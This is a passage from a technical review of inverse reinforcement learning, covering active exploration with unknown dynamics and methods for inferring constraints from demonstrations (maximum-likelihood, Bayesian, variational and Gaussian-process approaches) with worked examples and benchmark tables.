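Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may cover the unexplored directions first without any warm-up. In the muddy fields example, suppose the learner has no data and starts with a small artificial amount of information, 0.01 in every direction, so that the scores can be computed. It picks the 90% field first. The scores are then about 20 for the 50% field, 11 for the 60% field and 1 for the 90% field, so it picks the 50% field next. These two rounds cover both directions, whereas round-robin would use a third of its rounds on the 60% field. With 100 mazes, a warm-up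 of 33 rounds does not complete one pass through the set.

This example keeps the curvature fixed, so a poor early estimate does no harm. The warm-up protects against badly wrong curvature at the first estimates, which may not have occurred in these experiments.

### When the learner does not know the dynamics

The methods so far calculate or simulate what happens in each environment. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) consider a learner that has to discover the dynamics while it questions the expert. In their example, a person recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may prefer carrots, or may know that the treasure is almost impossible to reach. The learner has to explore the paths to find out.

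Lindner and colleagues build on 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues, which divided the error in a learned reward into error from misestimating the dynamics and error from misestimating the expert's policy. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm, TRAVEL, assumes a generative model, which lets the learner choose any state and action and immediately receive a sample of what follows. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, must reach a state by acting in the environment before it can learn anything there.

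AceIRL uses no prior. Instead of a posterior, it works with the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. At each time step, these rewards have the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a)V′(s′) − A(s, a),

where V and V′ are the values of states at this step and the next. A is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. (The paper prints a plus sign before the sum, but its definition of value requires a minus.) The learner has to estimate both P and the expert's choices. After n observations of an action in a state at time step h, the uncertainty about its reward is

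C = (H − h)R_max · min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), with ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and R_max is the largest possible reward. These intervals start wide. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and δ = 0.1, the learner needs about 180 observations of an action before C falls below its initial value.

A simple version, AceIRL Greedy, treats C as a reward and plans a route through the most uncertain parts of the environment. The full version predicts how much uncertainty will remain after the next batch of episodes, so it can spread its visits over several places. It also ignores uncertainty that affects only clearly suboptimal policies. It finds its route by solving a convex optimisation problem before every batch.

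Lindner and colleagues prove that AceIRL needs at most on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches their bound for uniform sampling with a generative model. A second bound can be lower when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives. AceIRL guarantees that each reward in the true feasible set has a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal policy loses at most ε in the environment explored, and vice versa. This does not identify the true reward, so it would still be unclear which of the two penalties in the ditch example is correct.

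The experiments measured the number of samples needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where the worst possible policy has a regret of 1. The figures are averages over 50 seeds, and the methods that explore in batches used 50 episodes per batch.

| Method | Generative model? | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVEL | yes | 1,560 | 1,120 |
| Uniform sampling | yes | 1,900 | 1,980 |
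| AceIRL | no | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Random exploration | no | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL Greedy | no | 24,180 | 16,240 |

AceIRL needed 40% to 50% fewer samples than random exploration, but seven to ten times as many as TRAVEL. In a small gridworld and in random environments, it did about as well as random exploration. With batches of 200 episodes on Four Paths, it lost most of its advantage.

Each sample consists of a step by the learner and a recommendation from the expert. Learning the dynamics requires only the step, so a learner that explored alone first might need the expert for far fewer than 10,000 samples. AceIRL does not separate the two, so its bound doesn't show how little of the expert's time would be enough.

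## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

The methods described so far represent everything the expert cares about as a reward. Some behaviour is easier to describe as a simple goal plus a limit. For example, a driver wants to arrive soon but stays below 100 km/h, even when late. A limit on states, actions or accumulated cost is a constraint if the expert respects it regardless of the reward.

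### The constrained problem

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost c(s, a) to the Markov decision process and looks for the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ε.

If costs are never negative, ε = 0 gives a hard constraint, under which the policy must never incur a cost. A positive ε gives a soft constraint, which lets the cost of some trajectories exceed ε as long as the average cost does not.

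In the inverse task, the learner has the demonstrations and usually the reward, and looks for the cost function that explains the expert's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The learner finds the best policy under the current constraint, then forbids states that this policy visits and the expert does not, and repeats both steps until the policy and the expert behave alike.

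### A limit or a price

In a single environment, a penalty can replace a constraint. Suppose that mud in the muddy-square example carries no penalty, but the expert may take at most half a muddy step per trip on average. Crossing is worth 90 and the three-square detour 70.2, so the best policy crosses on half of all trips. A penalty of 19.8 makes the two routes equally good, so this policy is also optimal under the penalty. This penalty is the Lagrange multiplier λ, at which the expert no longer gains by exceeding the limit.

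If the detour grows to four squares, its value falls to 62.2. An expert who respects the limit still crosses half the time, but the multiplier rises to 27.8. An apprentice that had learned a penalty of 19.8 would now cross on every trip. The same limit applies in the new environment, but the penalty needed to reproduce the expert's behaviour changes.

Any mud penalty above 100 produces the same behaviour as an outright ban, however long the detour, because even walking on the path forever reduces the total reward by only 10. But if the goal's reward rose from 100 to 1,000, an expert with a penalty of 150 would cross the mud, while an expert under a ban still would not.

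Behaviour in one environment depends only on the combination r − λc, so when the reward is unknown, many ways of splitting it into reward and cost fit equally well. Separating the two requires a known reward, several tasks with different rewards, or assumptions about the form each part can take. Even a known reward leaves many possible constraints, since the expert may have avoided a place because it was forbidden or because there was no reason to go there. Most methods therefore look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour.

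### The most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and the maximum entropy model. A constraint C simply removes the trajectories that violate it:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise,

where R(τ) is the return, with β folded into it, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed trajectories. Forbidding some trajectories makes all the others more probable by the same factor. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

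Take three routes with returns of 0, −1 and −2.

| Route | exp(return) | Probability without a constraint | Probability if route 1 is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

Forbidding route 1 reduces Z from 1.503 to 0.503. If five demonstrations all avoid route 1, they favour the ban over no constraint by (1.503/0.503)⁵, or about 238 to 1. The strength of this evidence depends on β. The odds would be only 7.6 to 1 if the expert chose at random, but about 7 × 10¹⁰ to 1 if β were five times as large, because the expert would then almost never miss the best route by accident.

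These odds compare the ban with no constraint. A penalty of 3 on route 1 explains the same five demonstrations nearly as well, with odds of only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the ban. A second task, in which route 1 offers an extra reward of 10, can separate the two. If the expert still avoids route 1, that single demonstration favours the ban over the penalty by about 2,200 to 1. However, a penalty of 20 would explain the demonstrations in both tasks almost as well as a ban.

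With no restriction on C, the most likely constraint forbids everything that the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore build the constraint from small pieces, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature, such as a type of terrain:

1. Under the constraints found so far, the computer calculates what share of trajectories would violate each candidate.
2. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates.
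3. It picks the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. If this candidate improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than a threshold, the computer adds it and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

Choosing one piece at a time can miss the best combination. After two additions, the constraints remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove. This guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of additions grows.

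The threshold guards against overfitting. It applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions, which, unlike the likelihood, does not depend on the number of demonstrations. If all five experts in the example took route 2, forbidding route 1 would lower the divergence by 1.09, and forbidding route 3 as well would lower it by another 0.31. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the algorithm would forbid both. Yet if only route 1 were forbidden, all five experts would still take route 2 by chance about one time in five. False constraints were also common in their tests when there were fewer than ten demonstrations and the threshold was very low.

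With 100 simulated demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm found constraints on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and the expert would rarely have made that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They obtained the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle, which is one practical way to learn a reward separately from a constraint. The algorithm located the middle of the obstacle but missed some of its squares and marked three free squares as blocked.

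The model is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. If even one demonstration breaks a rule, the algorithm cannot find that rule. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the same likelihood and extends it to continuous states and actions. It uses a neural network to give the probability that each action is allowed in each state, and a regularisation term penalises the network for forbidding too much.

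### Posteriors over constraints

An active learner has to track which constraints are still possible, but the greedy algorithm returns only one set. Suppose route 1 passes through two squares that the other routes avoid, and each square independently has a 10% prior chance of being forbidden. Forbidding either square, or both, explains the five demonstrations equally well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that at least one is forbidden rises to 98%, but the probability for each square rises to only 52%. Returning a single best answer would mean picking one of the squares arbitrarily.

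Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, compute a posterior over constraints. A six-by-six grid has about 69 billion possible sets of forbidden states, so their method, BICRL, samples them with a random walk, much as PolicyWalk samples rewards. Each candidate specifies which states are forbidden and the penalty for entering them. BICRL computes the action values for each candidate and multiplies the resulting probabilities of the expert's recorded actions. The share of samples in which a state is forbidden estimates the posterior probability that it is forbidden.

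Because this likelihood is a product over single actions, BICRL can learn from fragments of trajectories and in environments with random outcomes. It can also learn from imperfect experts. In the route example, suppose a sixth expert takes route 1. This rules out an absolute ban, but a penalty of 3 is still favoured over no penalty by 20 to 1. Every new candidate requires more planning, which takes computer time. A hierarchical version saves some of this time by inferring constraints in parts of the environment and combining the results.

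*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids the repeated planning by having a person sort demonstrations into groups from better to worse. The learner then looks for penalties that give trajectories in the better groups a higher average reward per step, by a margin. This only requires the computer to add up rewards along known trajectories, and the person does not have to compare every pair of demonstrations.

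Sampling sets of states is impractical in continuous spaces. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a variational method, VICRL, that replaces the samples with a neural network. For every state and action, the network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over φ, the degree from 0 to 1 to which the action is allowed in that state. The cost is 1 − φ. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.05, so the network's output can distinguish complete uncertainty about φ from fair confidence in an intermediate value. Training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and penalises distance from a prior, as in AVRIL.

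VICRL describes each state and action separately, which loses information about how their constraints depend on each other. For the two squares above, it could represent the 52% chance that each is forbidden, but treating them as independent would give a 23% chance that neither is forbidden, when the correct figure is 2%. An active learner using this approximation could misestimate what a new demonstration would reveal.

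The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes a 2024 method by Subramanian and colleagues that uses a low quantile of the Beta distribution instead of a random draw. The method aims to infer a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, so the user can see when there are enough to reach the desired performance at that confidence.

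### Where a path touches the constraint

When the expert is nearly optimal and the objective it minimises is known, the shape of a demonstration can directly reveal the boundary of the forbidden region. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2022) introduced a method based on this idea, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) builds on it. The unknown constraint is a function g(x) that is at most 0 where the expert may go and positive elsewhere. The expert minimises the sum of squared distances between successive points, and each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small allowed change would improve it.

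Such a path satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. For an expert who can move freely in any direction, they require at every point x_t between the start and the goal that

g(x_t) ≤ 0, λ_t ≥ 0, λ_t g(x_t) = 0,

2(2x_t − x_{t−1} − x_{t+1}) + λ_t ∇g(x_t) = 0.

The multiplier λ_t measures how strongly the constraint pushes on the path at x_t. Because λ_t g(x_t) = 0, the constraint can push only where the path touches the boundary. The expression in brackets is zero on a straight stretch with equal steps but nonzero where the path bends, so at a bend λ_t must be positive and x_t must lie on the boundary.

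For a path through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the expression in brackets is (0, 2) at the middle point, so λ_t ∇g must equal (0, −4). The function g increases downwards, so the forbidden region lies just below (1, 1) and its edge is horizontal there. One bend thus gives the learner a point on the boundary and the direction of the boundary at that point.

Real dynamics and known constraints add further terms to the last equation. A car that cannot turn on the spot has to drive in a curve to change direction, even on an empty field, so such a curve is not evidence of an obstacle.

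The learner then fits a Gaussian process to g, using the value 0 and the estimated slope at every point where a demonstration touches the boundary. The kernel links neighbouring points, unlike VICRL's separate Beta distributions. Qiu and colleagues draw whole functions from this posterior, each a possible constraint, and use them to choose further demonstrations.

This method extracts much more from a demonstration than the maximum entropy model does, but it relies more on the expert being right. An unnecessary detour is only weak evidence of an obstacle if the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, but it is proof if the learner assumes the expert satisfies the optimality conditions exactly. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, looks for constraints with flat boundaries that come as close as possible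 to satisfying these conditions. In simulations, these constraints were less restrictive than those of a baseline method and about as safe.

### The main benchmark

Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers observe, so a constraint learned from real drivers is hard to check. Liu and colleagues instead imposed known constraints in their benchmark and trained simulated experts to respect them. Five of its tasks are standard control problems with a limit on position, and the apprentice can earn more reward by crossing it. The other two use recorded motorway traffic, with a maximum speed of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres.

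The benchmark compares VICRL with three methods that learn a single constraint. GACL adds a penalty to the reward. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's trajectories from the apprentice's. MECL is the neural-network extension of Scobee and Sastry's method. The table gives the share of test runs that violated the true constraint, followed in brackets by the average reward collected without a violation.

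| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% (3,480) | 47% (870) | 40% (3,020) | 0% (3,810) |
| Ant | 0% (7,210) | 0% (12,000) | 0% (8,550) | 2% (13,700) |
| Pendulum | 100% (0.9) | 58% (5.7) | 73% (1.0) | 39% (6.6) |
| Walker | 0% (28) | 0% (49) | 19% (127) | 7% (93) |
| Swimmer | 42% (578) | 84% (141) | 88% (64) | 59% (191) |
| Motorway, speed | 14% (−19.3) | 33% (−0.3) | 31% (1.0) | 24% (−0.9) |
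| Motorway, gap | 19% (−17.0) | 33% (3.8) | 41% (2.2) | 31% (4.6) |

VICRL earned the most reward in four of the seven tasks, but no method was best in all of them. Liu and colleagues attribute its results to caution, since its apprentice has to satisfy all the constraints sampled from the posterior. GACL had the lowest or joint lowest violation rate in six tasks, but its rewards on the motorway were far below those of the other methods. None of the methods was reliable enough for a real road, as even GACL broke the speed limit in one run out of seven.

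Liu and colleagues also mixed violations into the demonstrations. As the share of trajectories with a violation rose from 20% to 80%, the apprentices broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. GACL and BC2L deteriorated most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

The benchmark tests a learned constraint by the apprentice's behaviour under the expert's reward. A penalty and a constraint can lead to the same behaviour under that reward, so a good result does not show that the learned constraint would still hold if the reward changed.

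### Is a separate constraint worth learning?

Learning a constraint usually takes three nested optimisations, for the cost function, the multiplier and the policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the simpler approach of inferring r − λc directly with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) also ask whether a classic reward-learning algorithm would be enough.

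According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the simpler approach makes training more stable, but its results are harder to transfer. In the mud example, the penalty of 19.8 fails as soon as the detour gets longer. To extract the cost function from the combination afterwards, the computer would need the right multiplier, and finding that is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. The simpler approach therefore makes most sense when the apprentice will do the same task in the same environment as the expert.

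In 2025, Qiu and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first method to actively choose demonstrations for inferring constraints in continuous spaces.

### When the reward is unknown too

A learner can do without the reward by combining only behaviours already known to be safe. The survey describes a 2024 method by Lindner and colleagues that does this for several experts who pursue different goals under the same constraint. Suppose one expert averages no muddy steps and 10 minutes per trip, and another averages two muddy steps and 6 minutes. Choosing between their policies at random with equal probability gives an average of one muddy step and 8 minutes. If both experts keep a weighted sum of these averages within some limit, the mixture does too.

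The learner treats every policy outside such mixtures as unsafe. It would reject a new, mud-free 6-minute route, even though that route has no more mud than the first expert's trips and takes no longer than the second's. Kim and colleagues (2023) reduce this caution by supplying each task's reward and a class of plausible constraints, then looking for one constraint in that class that explains all the tasks.

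Other methods infer the reward and the constraint together by restricting the form each can take. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) did this for robot manipulation, where a constraint such as keeping a tool aligned may apply during only part of a movement. Their method divides a demonstration into segments and gives each segment one goal state and its own local constraints. Since the goal alone cannot account for a detour on the way to it, the method attributes the detour to the constraints. Liu and Zhu (2022) instead write both the reward and the constraint as weighted sums of known features, which gives a unique constraint for each candidate reward.

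Jang and colleagues (2023) infer a combined reward and, in the same optimisation, split it into a task reward and a constraint. A person lists the features that belong to the task, such as distance to the target. The method fits as much of the behaviour as it can with a reward built from those features, and treats the remainder as a constraint that can be reused in other tasks. If the person leaves out a feature that matters only to the original task, such as finishing near a charging point, it will become part of the constraint and the robot will wrongly apply it in other tasks. The constraint is also only a penalty, so a large enough reward in a new task can outweigh it.

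## Choosing demonstrations that reveal constraints

Unlike a reward, which usually influences every decision the expert makes, a constraint influences only the decisions where it rules out what the expert would otherwise do. Suppose a round pond with a radius of 5 metres lies somewhere in a field. An expert who crosses the field in a straight line shows only that there is no water along that line. Walks that all keep to one side of the field can tell the learner almost nothing about where the pond is, but a single walk that bends round the pond gives the learner points on its edge. The learner therefore has a lot to gain from choosing the expert's starting point and destination.

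### Scoring trips with a posterior over constraints

Papadimitriou and colleagues' method, BICRL, computes a posterior over constraints, and they name active learning as one use of it. The posterior shows which constraints are still uncertain, and queries can be ranked by their expected information gain about these constraints, as they can for rewards.

In the example from the previous section, route 1 passes through two squares that the other routes avoid. After five demonstrations that all avoid route 1, each of these two squares has a 52% chance of being forbidden. The learner can ask for a sixth demonstration.

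| Sixth trip | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| A trip on which no reasonable route crosses either square | 0 |
| The original trip again | 0.08 |
| A trip whose best route crosses only the first square, with a detour that costs 1 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a detour that costs 5 | 0.97 |

Repeating the original trip can only help to show whether both squares are free, which the learner already considers very unlikely. The third trip distinguishes between the two squares, but an expert who makes mistakes takes the short detour 27% of the time even if the square is free. When the detour reduces the reward by 5, the expert almost never takes it without a reason, so the route chosen gives a nearly definite answer about whether the square is free. The most informative trips are those on which the expert would lose a lot of reward by avoiding the square in doubt.

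Scoring every trip takes computing time. A six-by-six grid has 1,260 pairs of start and goal. Planning for one goal covers every start, so 250 sampled constraints require solving 36 × 250 = 9,000 planning problems per round.

### GP-ACL: making the path press against the boundary

A continuous space has infinitely many pairs of start and goal, so Qiu and colleagues construct their queries instead of scoring a list of them. Ideally, the learner would maximise

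Σ var[g(x_t)], summed over the points x_t where the demonstration touches the boundary.

Here g is the unknown constraint function, positive where the expert may not go, and var[g(x)] is the variance of the Gaussian process at x. But to predict where the expert's path will touch the boundary, the learner would have to know the constraint already. The algorithm, GP-ACL (for Gaussian process-based active constraint learning), replaces this problem with smaller ones that the computer can solve:

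1. It fits the Gaussian process to the points where earlier demonstrations touched the boundary.
2. It draws several functions from the Gaussian process. Each is a possible constraint with its own boundary.
3. On each of these boundaries, it finds the point where the variance of the Gaussian process is highest.
4. For each of these points, it chooses start and goal states so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary there.
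5. It obtains a demonstration for each pair of start and goal.
6. It works out where the new paths touched the true boundary, adds these points to the data and returns to step 1.

Without step 2, the learner would have only the average constraint, whose boundary is a single best guess. The sampled boundaries agree where demonstrations have already touched the obstacle and diverge elsewhere, so they show where the true boundary might still lie. Qiu and colleagues usually multiply the random part of each sample by 0.3, which keeps the samples closer to the average than unscaled samples from the Gaussian process would be.

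A sampled boundary can also run through free space far from any data. If the learner sends the expert there, the expert goes straight across without touching a constraint. This proves that every point on the path is free, but GP-ACL discards this information because it trains only on points where a path touches the boundary. The variance in that area stays the same, so the learner can send the expert back in the next round.

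### Two ways to choose the start and goal

Step 4 depends on the shape of the obstacle near the target point. Suppose the centre of the pond is at (0, 0) and the target is the northernmost point of its edge, (0, 5). The computer moves a small distance from the target into the forbidden region, say 1 metre, to (0, 4). From there it searches east and west, parallel to the edge at the target, and takes the nearest point in each direction that it classifies as safe. If the sampled boundary is correct, these points are just beyond (−3, 4) and (3, 4).

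The straight line between them runs through water. The shortest dry path follows the pond's edge over the top, past the target, for about 6.4 metres. In three dimensions, many lines are parallel to the surface at the target, so the computer first searches for the one with the longest stretch inside the sampled obstacle.

This search suits places where the obstacle bulges outwards. One obstacle in the experiments is shaped like an hourglass. According to the formula in the appendix, it is about 7.4 units wide at its two bulges and 2.6 at the waist. If the target is on the right side of the waist, a line parallel to the edge runs through both bulges and comes out at the top and bottom. The shortest path between those ends goes round the bulges and passes about 2.4 units from the waist.

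GP-ACL therefore also searches at right angles to the edge. This places the start on one side of the waist and the goal on the other, so the expert has to go round one of the bulges. The learner does not know the true shape, so it uses both searches for every target. With ten sampled constraints, the expert must give 20 demonstrations per round. All the samples share the same variances, and the algorithm does not prevent several of them from producing nearly the same target.

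Even the second search does not make the path press against the waist itself. Where an obstacle pushes on a path, the midpoint between the neighbouring points of the path lies inside the obstacle. Where the boundary curves inwards, that midpoint is free, so the expert could shorten the path by moving there. An expert who can move in any direction and wants the shortest path will therefore never press against an inward curve. The Gaussian process has to fill in the waist from points on either side of it. (Inertia or a wide turning circle could still push a path into such a place.)

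Flat walls cause a similar problem. A path along a flat wall is straight, so we cannot use the optimality conditions to distinguish it from a straight path across open ground. The expert's path around a rectangular obstacle therefore reveals only the corners.

### Accuracy against random starts and goals

Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a learner that chose starts and goals at random. In most experiments, GP-ACL made two rounds of queries after an initial set of demonstrations. The table gives the share of randomly sampled points that each learner correctly classified as free or forbidden. The point mass is an object that the controls accelerate directly, and the unicycle must turn before it can change direction.

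| System | Obstacle | GP-ACL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | rounded diamond | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle | two ellipses | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle | shape with a waist | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
| Quadcopter | hourglass | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |
| Point mass, 2D | rounded diamond | 0.9952 | 0.99 |
| Point mass, 2D | two ellipses | 0.996 | 0.9868 |
| Point mass, 2D | shape with a waist | 0.9956 | 0.9652 |
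| Point mass, 2D | rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 |
| Point mass, 3D | three joined ellipsoids | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |

GP-ACL was more accurate than random queries in every case. For the unicycle and the shape with a waist, it misclassified 11 of 2,500 points, compared with 127 for random queries. For the quadcopter, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the mistakes that GP-ACL avoided were near the edges of the obstacles. The improvement was proportionally smallest on the rectangle, where the error rate fell from 3.1% to 2.4%. This may be because paths touch the rectangle only at its corners, and a smooth Gaussian process also has difficulty representing sharp corners.

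These accuracies depend on how much open ground surrounds the obstacle, since points far from it are easy to classify. They also combine two kinds of error. Marking free ground as forbidden makes the robot take detours, while marking an obstacle as free can make it crash. The results do not include a measure of variation between runs.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a seven-joint robot arm, both in simulation and on hardware with a physical obstacle. They report that it again did better than random sampling, but they give no accuracy for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. A single percentage would mean little in seven dimensions, because an ellipsoid fills only 3.7% of the smallest box around it, so a learner that marked the whole box as free would be right 96% of the time.

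In the simulations, the expert was a trajectory optimiser that was given the true constraint. The learner was given the dynamics and the cost function that the optimiser minimised. GP-ACL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but these experiments do not show how many a person would have to give.

### Exploring for constraints when the dynamics are unknown

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) drops the assumption that the learner knows the dynamics. The learner knows the reward and moves through the environment, observing where each action leads. It also sees an action that the expert would take in every state it visits. AceIRL explores in much the same way, but learns rewards rather than costs.

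Yue and colleagues do not use a posterior. They define the feasible cost set, which contains the cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour while forbidding as little as possible. It divides the actions in each state into three classes:

- Actions the expert takes must have the same long-run cost as the expert's policy.
- Actions the expert never takes, although they would earn more reward, must have a higher long-run cost.
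- Actions the expert never takes, and which would earn no more reward, get no extra cost.

If mud carries no penalty, an expert who always takes the detour around the muddy square gives up 19.8 in reward, so crossing belongs in the second class and must violate the constraint. If the reward already included a penalty of 30 for mud, crossing would be worth less than the detour and would belong in the third class, so the detour would give no evidence of a constraint.

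Every feasible cost function has the form

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a)A(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where A is the additional reward from taking the action once and following the expert afterwards, ζ is a set of weights that are zero or more, and V is the long-run cost of the expert's policy. For a hard constraint V is zero, so an action's cost is proportional to the reward the expert gave up by avoiding it. For a soft constraint, the theory requires an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. This rules out the expert in the previous section who crosses the mud on half of all trips.

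The learner has to estimate both the dynamics and the expert's choices. After n observations of an action in a state, the uncertainty about its cost is

C = min{σ√(ℓ/2n), C_max}, with ℓ = log(36SAn²/δ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, C_max is the largest possible cost and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The factor σ grows as γ approaches 1 and as the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's policy shrinks.

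### BEAR and PCSE

The first of their two strategies, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), treats C as a reward, as AceIRL Greedy does, and plans a new route after each batch of episodes. To reach an accuracy of u in the long-run costs, it needs at most on the order of

σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²u²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that σ is at least √2 times C_max.

BEAR also explores regions that no good policy would visit. The second strategy, PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration), limits exploration to policies that could still be optimal. Their estimated reward must be close to the best, and their estimated cost must be not far above the lowest achievable cost. Both margins shrink as the estimates improve. PCSE restricts exploration this way because constraints matter mainly where the reward would otherwise attract the learner.

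PCSE never has a worse bound than BEAR, and it can have a better one, of order

σ²SA(6u′ + ε)² / (Δ²u²),

where u′ is the accuracy one round earlier, ε is the limit on accumulated cost and Δ is the smallest difference in long-run cost between an action and the best policy. (As printed, Δ covers every action, including those of the best policy, for which the difference is zero. The bound makes sense only if it leaves these out.) For a hard constraint ε is zero, and if u′ is close to u, the accuracy cancels and leaves 36σ²SA/Δ². Asking for more accuracy then hardly raises the bound. Constraints are easier to infer when breaking them is much more costly than obeying them.

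Both bounds are very loose. In a problem with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a smallest reward difference of 0.1, σ is about 3,500. The learner then needs about 300 million observations of an action before C falls below its initial value. Until then, every action looks equally uncertain, so BEAR has no basis for choosing one route over another. A practical version needs a far smaller factor than σ.

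On four gridworlds in which 5% of actions were random, Yue and colleagues compared the two strategies with random exploration, ε-greedy exploration (mostly the best known action, sometimes a random one), maximum-entropy exploration and upper confidence bounds. All six strategies reached similar rewards and costs in the end, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. In two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because entering some forbidden squares would not have helped the expert, so it would have behaved the same way had they been allowed. Yue and colleagues also tested PCSE in a continuous maze with noisy observations, although the theory covers only finite sets of states.

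Yue and colleagues published the work in 2025 with the same two strategies. Neither strategy saves the expert's time by observing only the choices that are still uncertain, and AceIRL doesn't either.

### Bayesian optimisation with an unknown constraint

Bayesian optimisation can also use a Gaussian process to model a constraint, but it evaluates the constraint directly. Suppose a factory wants to find the oven settings that give the strongest part without cracks. Each test bakes a part at one setting and measures its strength and its cracks. One Gaussian process models the strength and another models the cracks. A simple acquisition function multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the constraint holds:

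score(x) = EI(x) × P(g(x) ≤ 0).

A setting with an expected improvement of 0.5 and a 90% chance of no cracks scores 0.45. One with an expected improvement of 1.2 and a 30% chance scores 0.36, so the factory tests the first.

GP-ACL chooses the start and goal of each demonstration, but the expert's path determines where it gets information about g. Wherever the path touches the constraint boundary, GP-ACL learns that g is zero and which direction the boundary runs. Unlike the factory, which needs only an oven to take its measurements, GP-ACL needs an expert who knows the constraint and follows a known cost function.

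The two methods also carry different risks near the boundary. Suppose a wall stands between 0 and 8 metres away, and a robot can only try a position and see whether it collides. Finding the wall to within 10 centimetres takes up to seven tests, and every test beyond the wall causes a collision. A demonstrated path that bends round the end of the wall shows where that end is without any collision.

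The factory needs to know the limit on cracks only near the best setting, but a robot that will later travel between many places needs the whole outline of the obstacle. GP-ACL therefore looks for the most uncertain part of the boundary, wherever it lies.

Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that combines Bayesian optimisation with active constraint learning to design manufacturing processes. Qiu and colleagues see it as an advantage that GP-ACL does not need examples of behaviour that violates the constraint, which matters when a violation would damage a robot or injure someone.

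### How safe is a query near the boundary?

A good query for GP-ACL makes the expert pass as close to the forbidden region as possible. This is safer than letting the learner find the boundary by trial and error, because the expert already knows where it is. But the shortest path leaves no margin, so any slip breaks the constraint. A person would probably stay half a metre from the pond, and the learner would then infer a pond with a radius of 5.5 metres, which would make it too cautious but safe.

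The start and goal states are a more serious risk, because the learner chooses them without knowing the true boundary. GP-ACL requires them to be safe under the sampled constraint and safe with at least a chosen probability under the Gaussian process. (The printed formula for this probability appears to have its sign reversed, since it would require the states to be probably forbidden.) Qiu and colleagues set this probability to 0.55, but to 0.3 for the starting states in the search at right angles to the edge. The learner may therefore ask the expert to start at a point that the learner considers up to 70% likely to be forbidden. In practice, the optimisation often treats these requirements as penalties, so the chosen states can violate them.

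Safer starting points would reveal less of the boundary, but still a useful part of it. In the pond example, suppose the learner correctly estimates where the line meets the edge, but each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre.

| Required probability of a safe start and goal | Distance from the edge along the line (metres) | Length of edge that the path follows (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 4.9 |
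| 0.95 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.0 |

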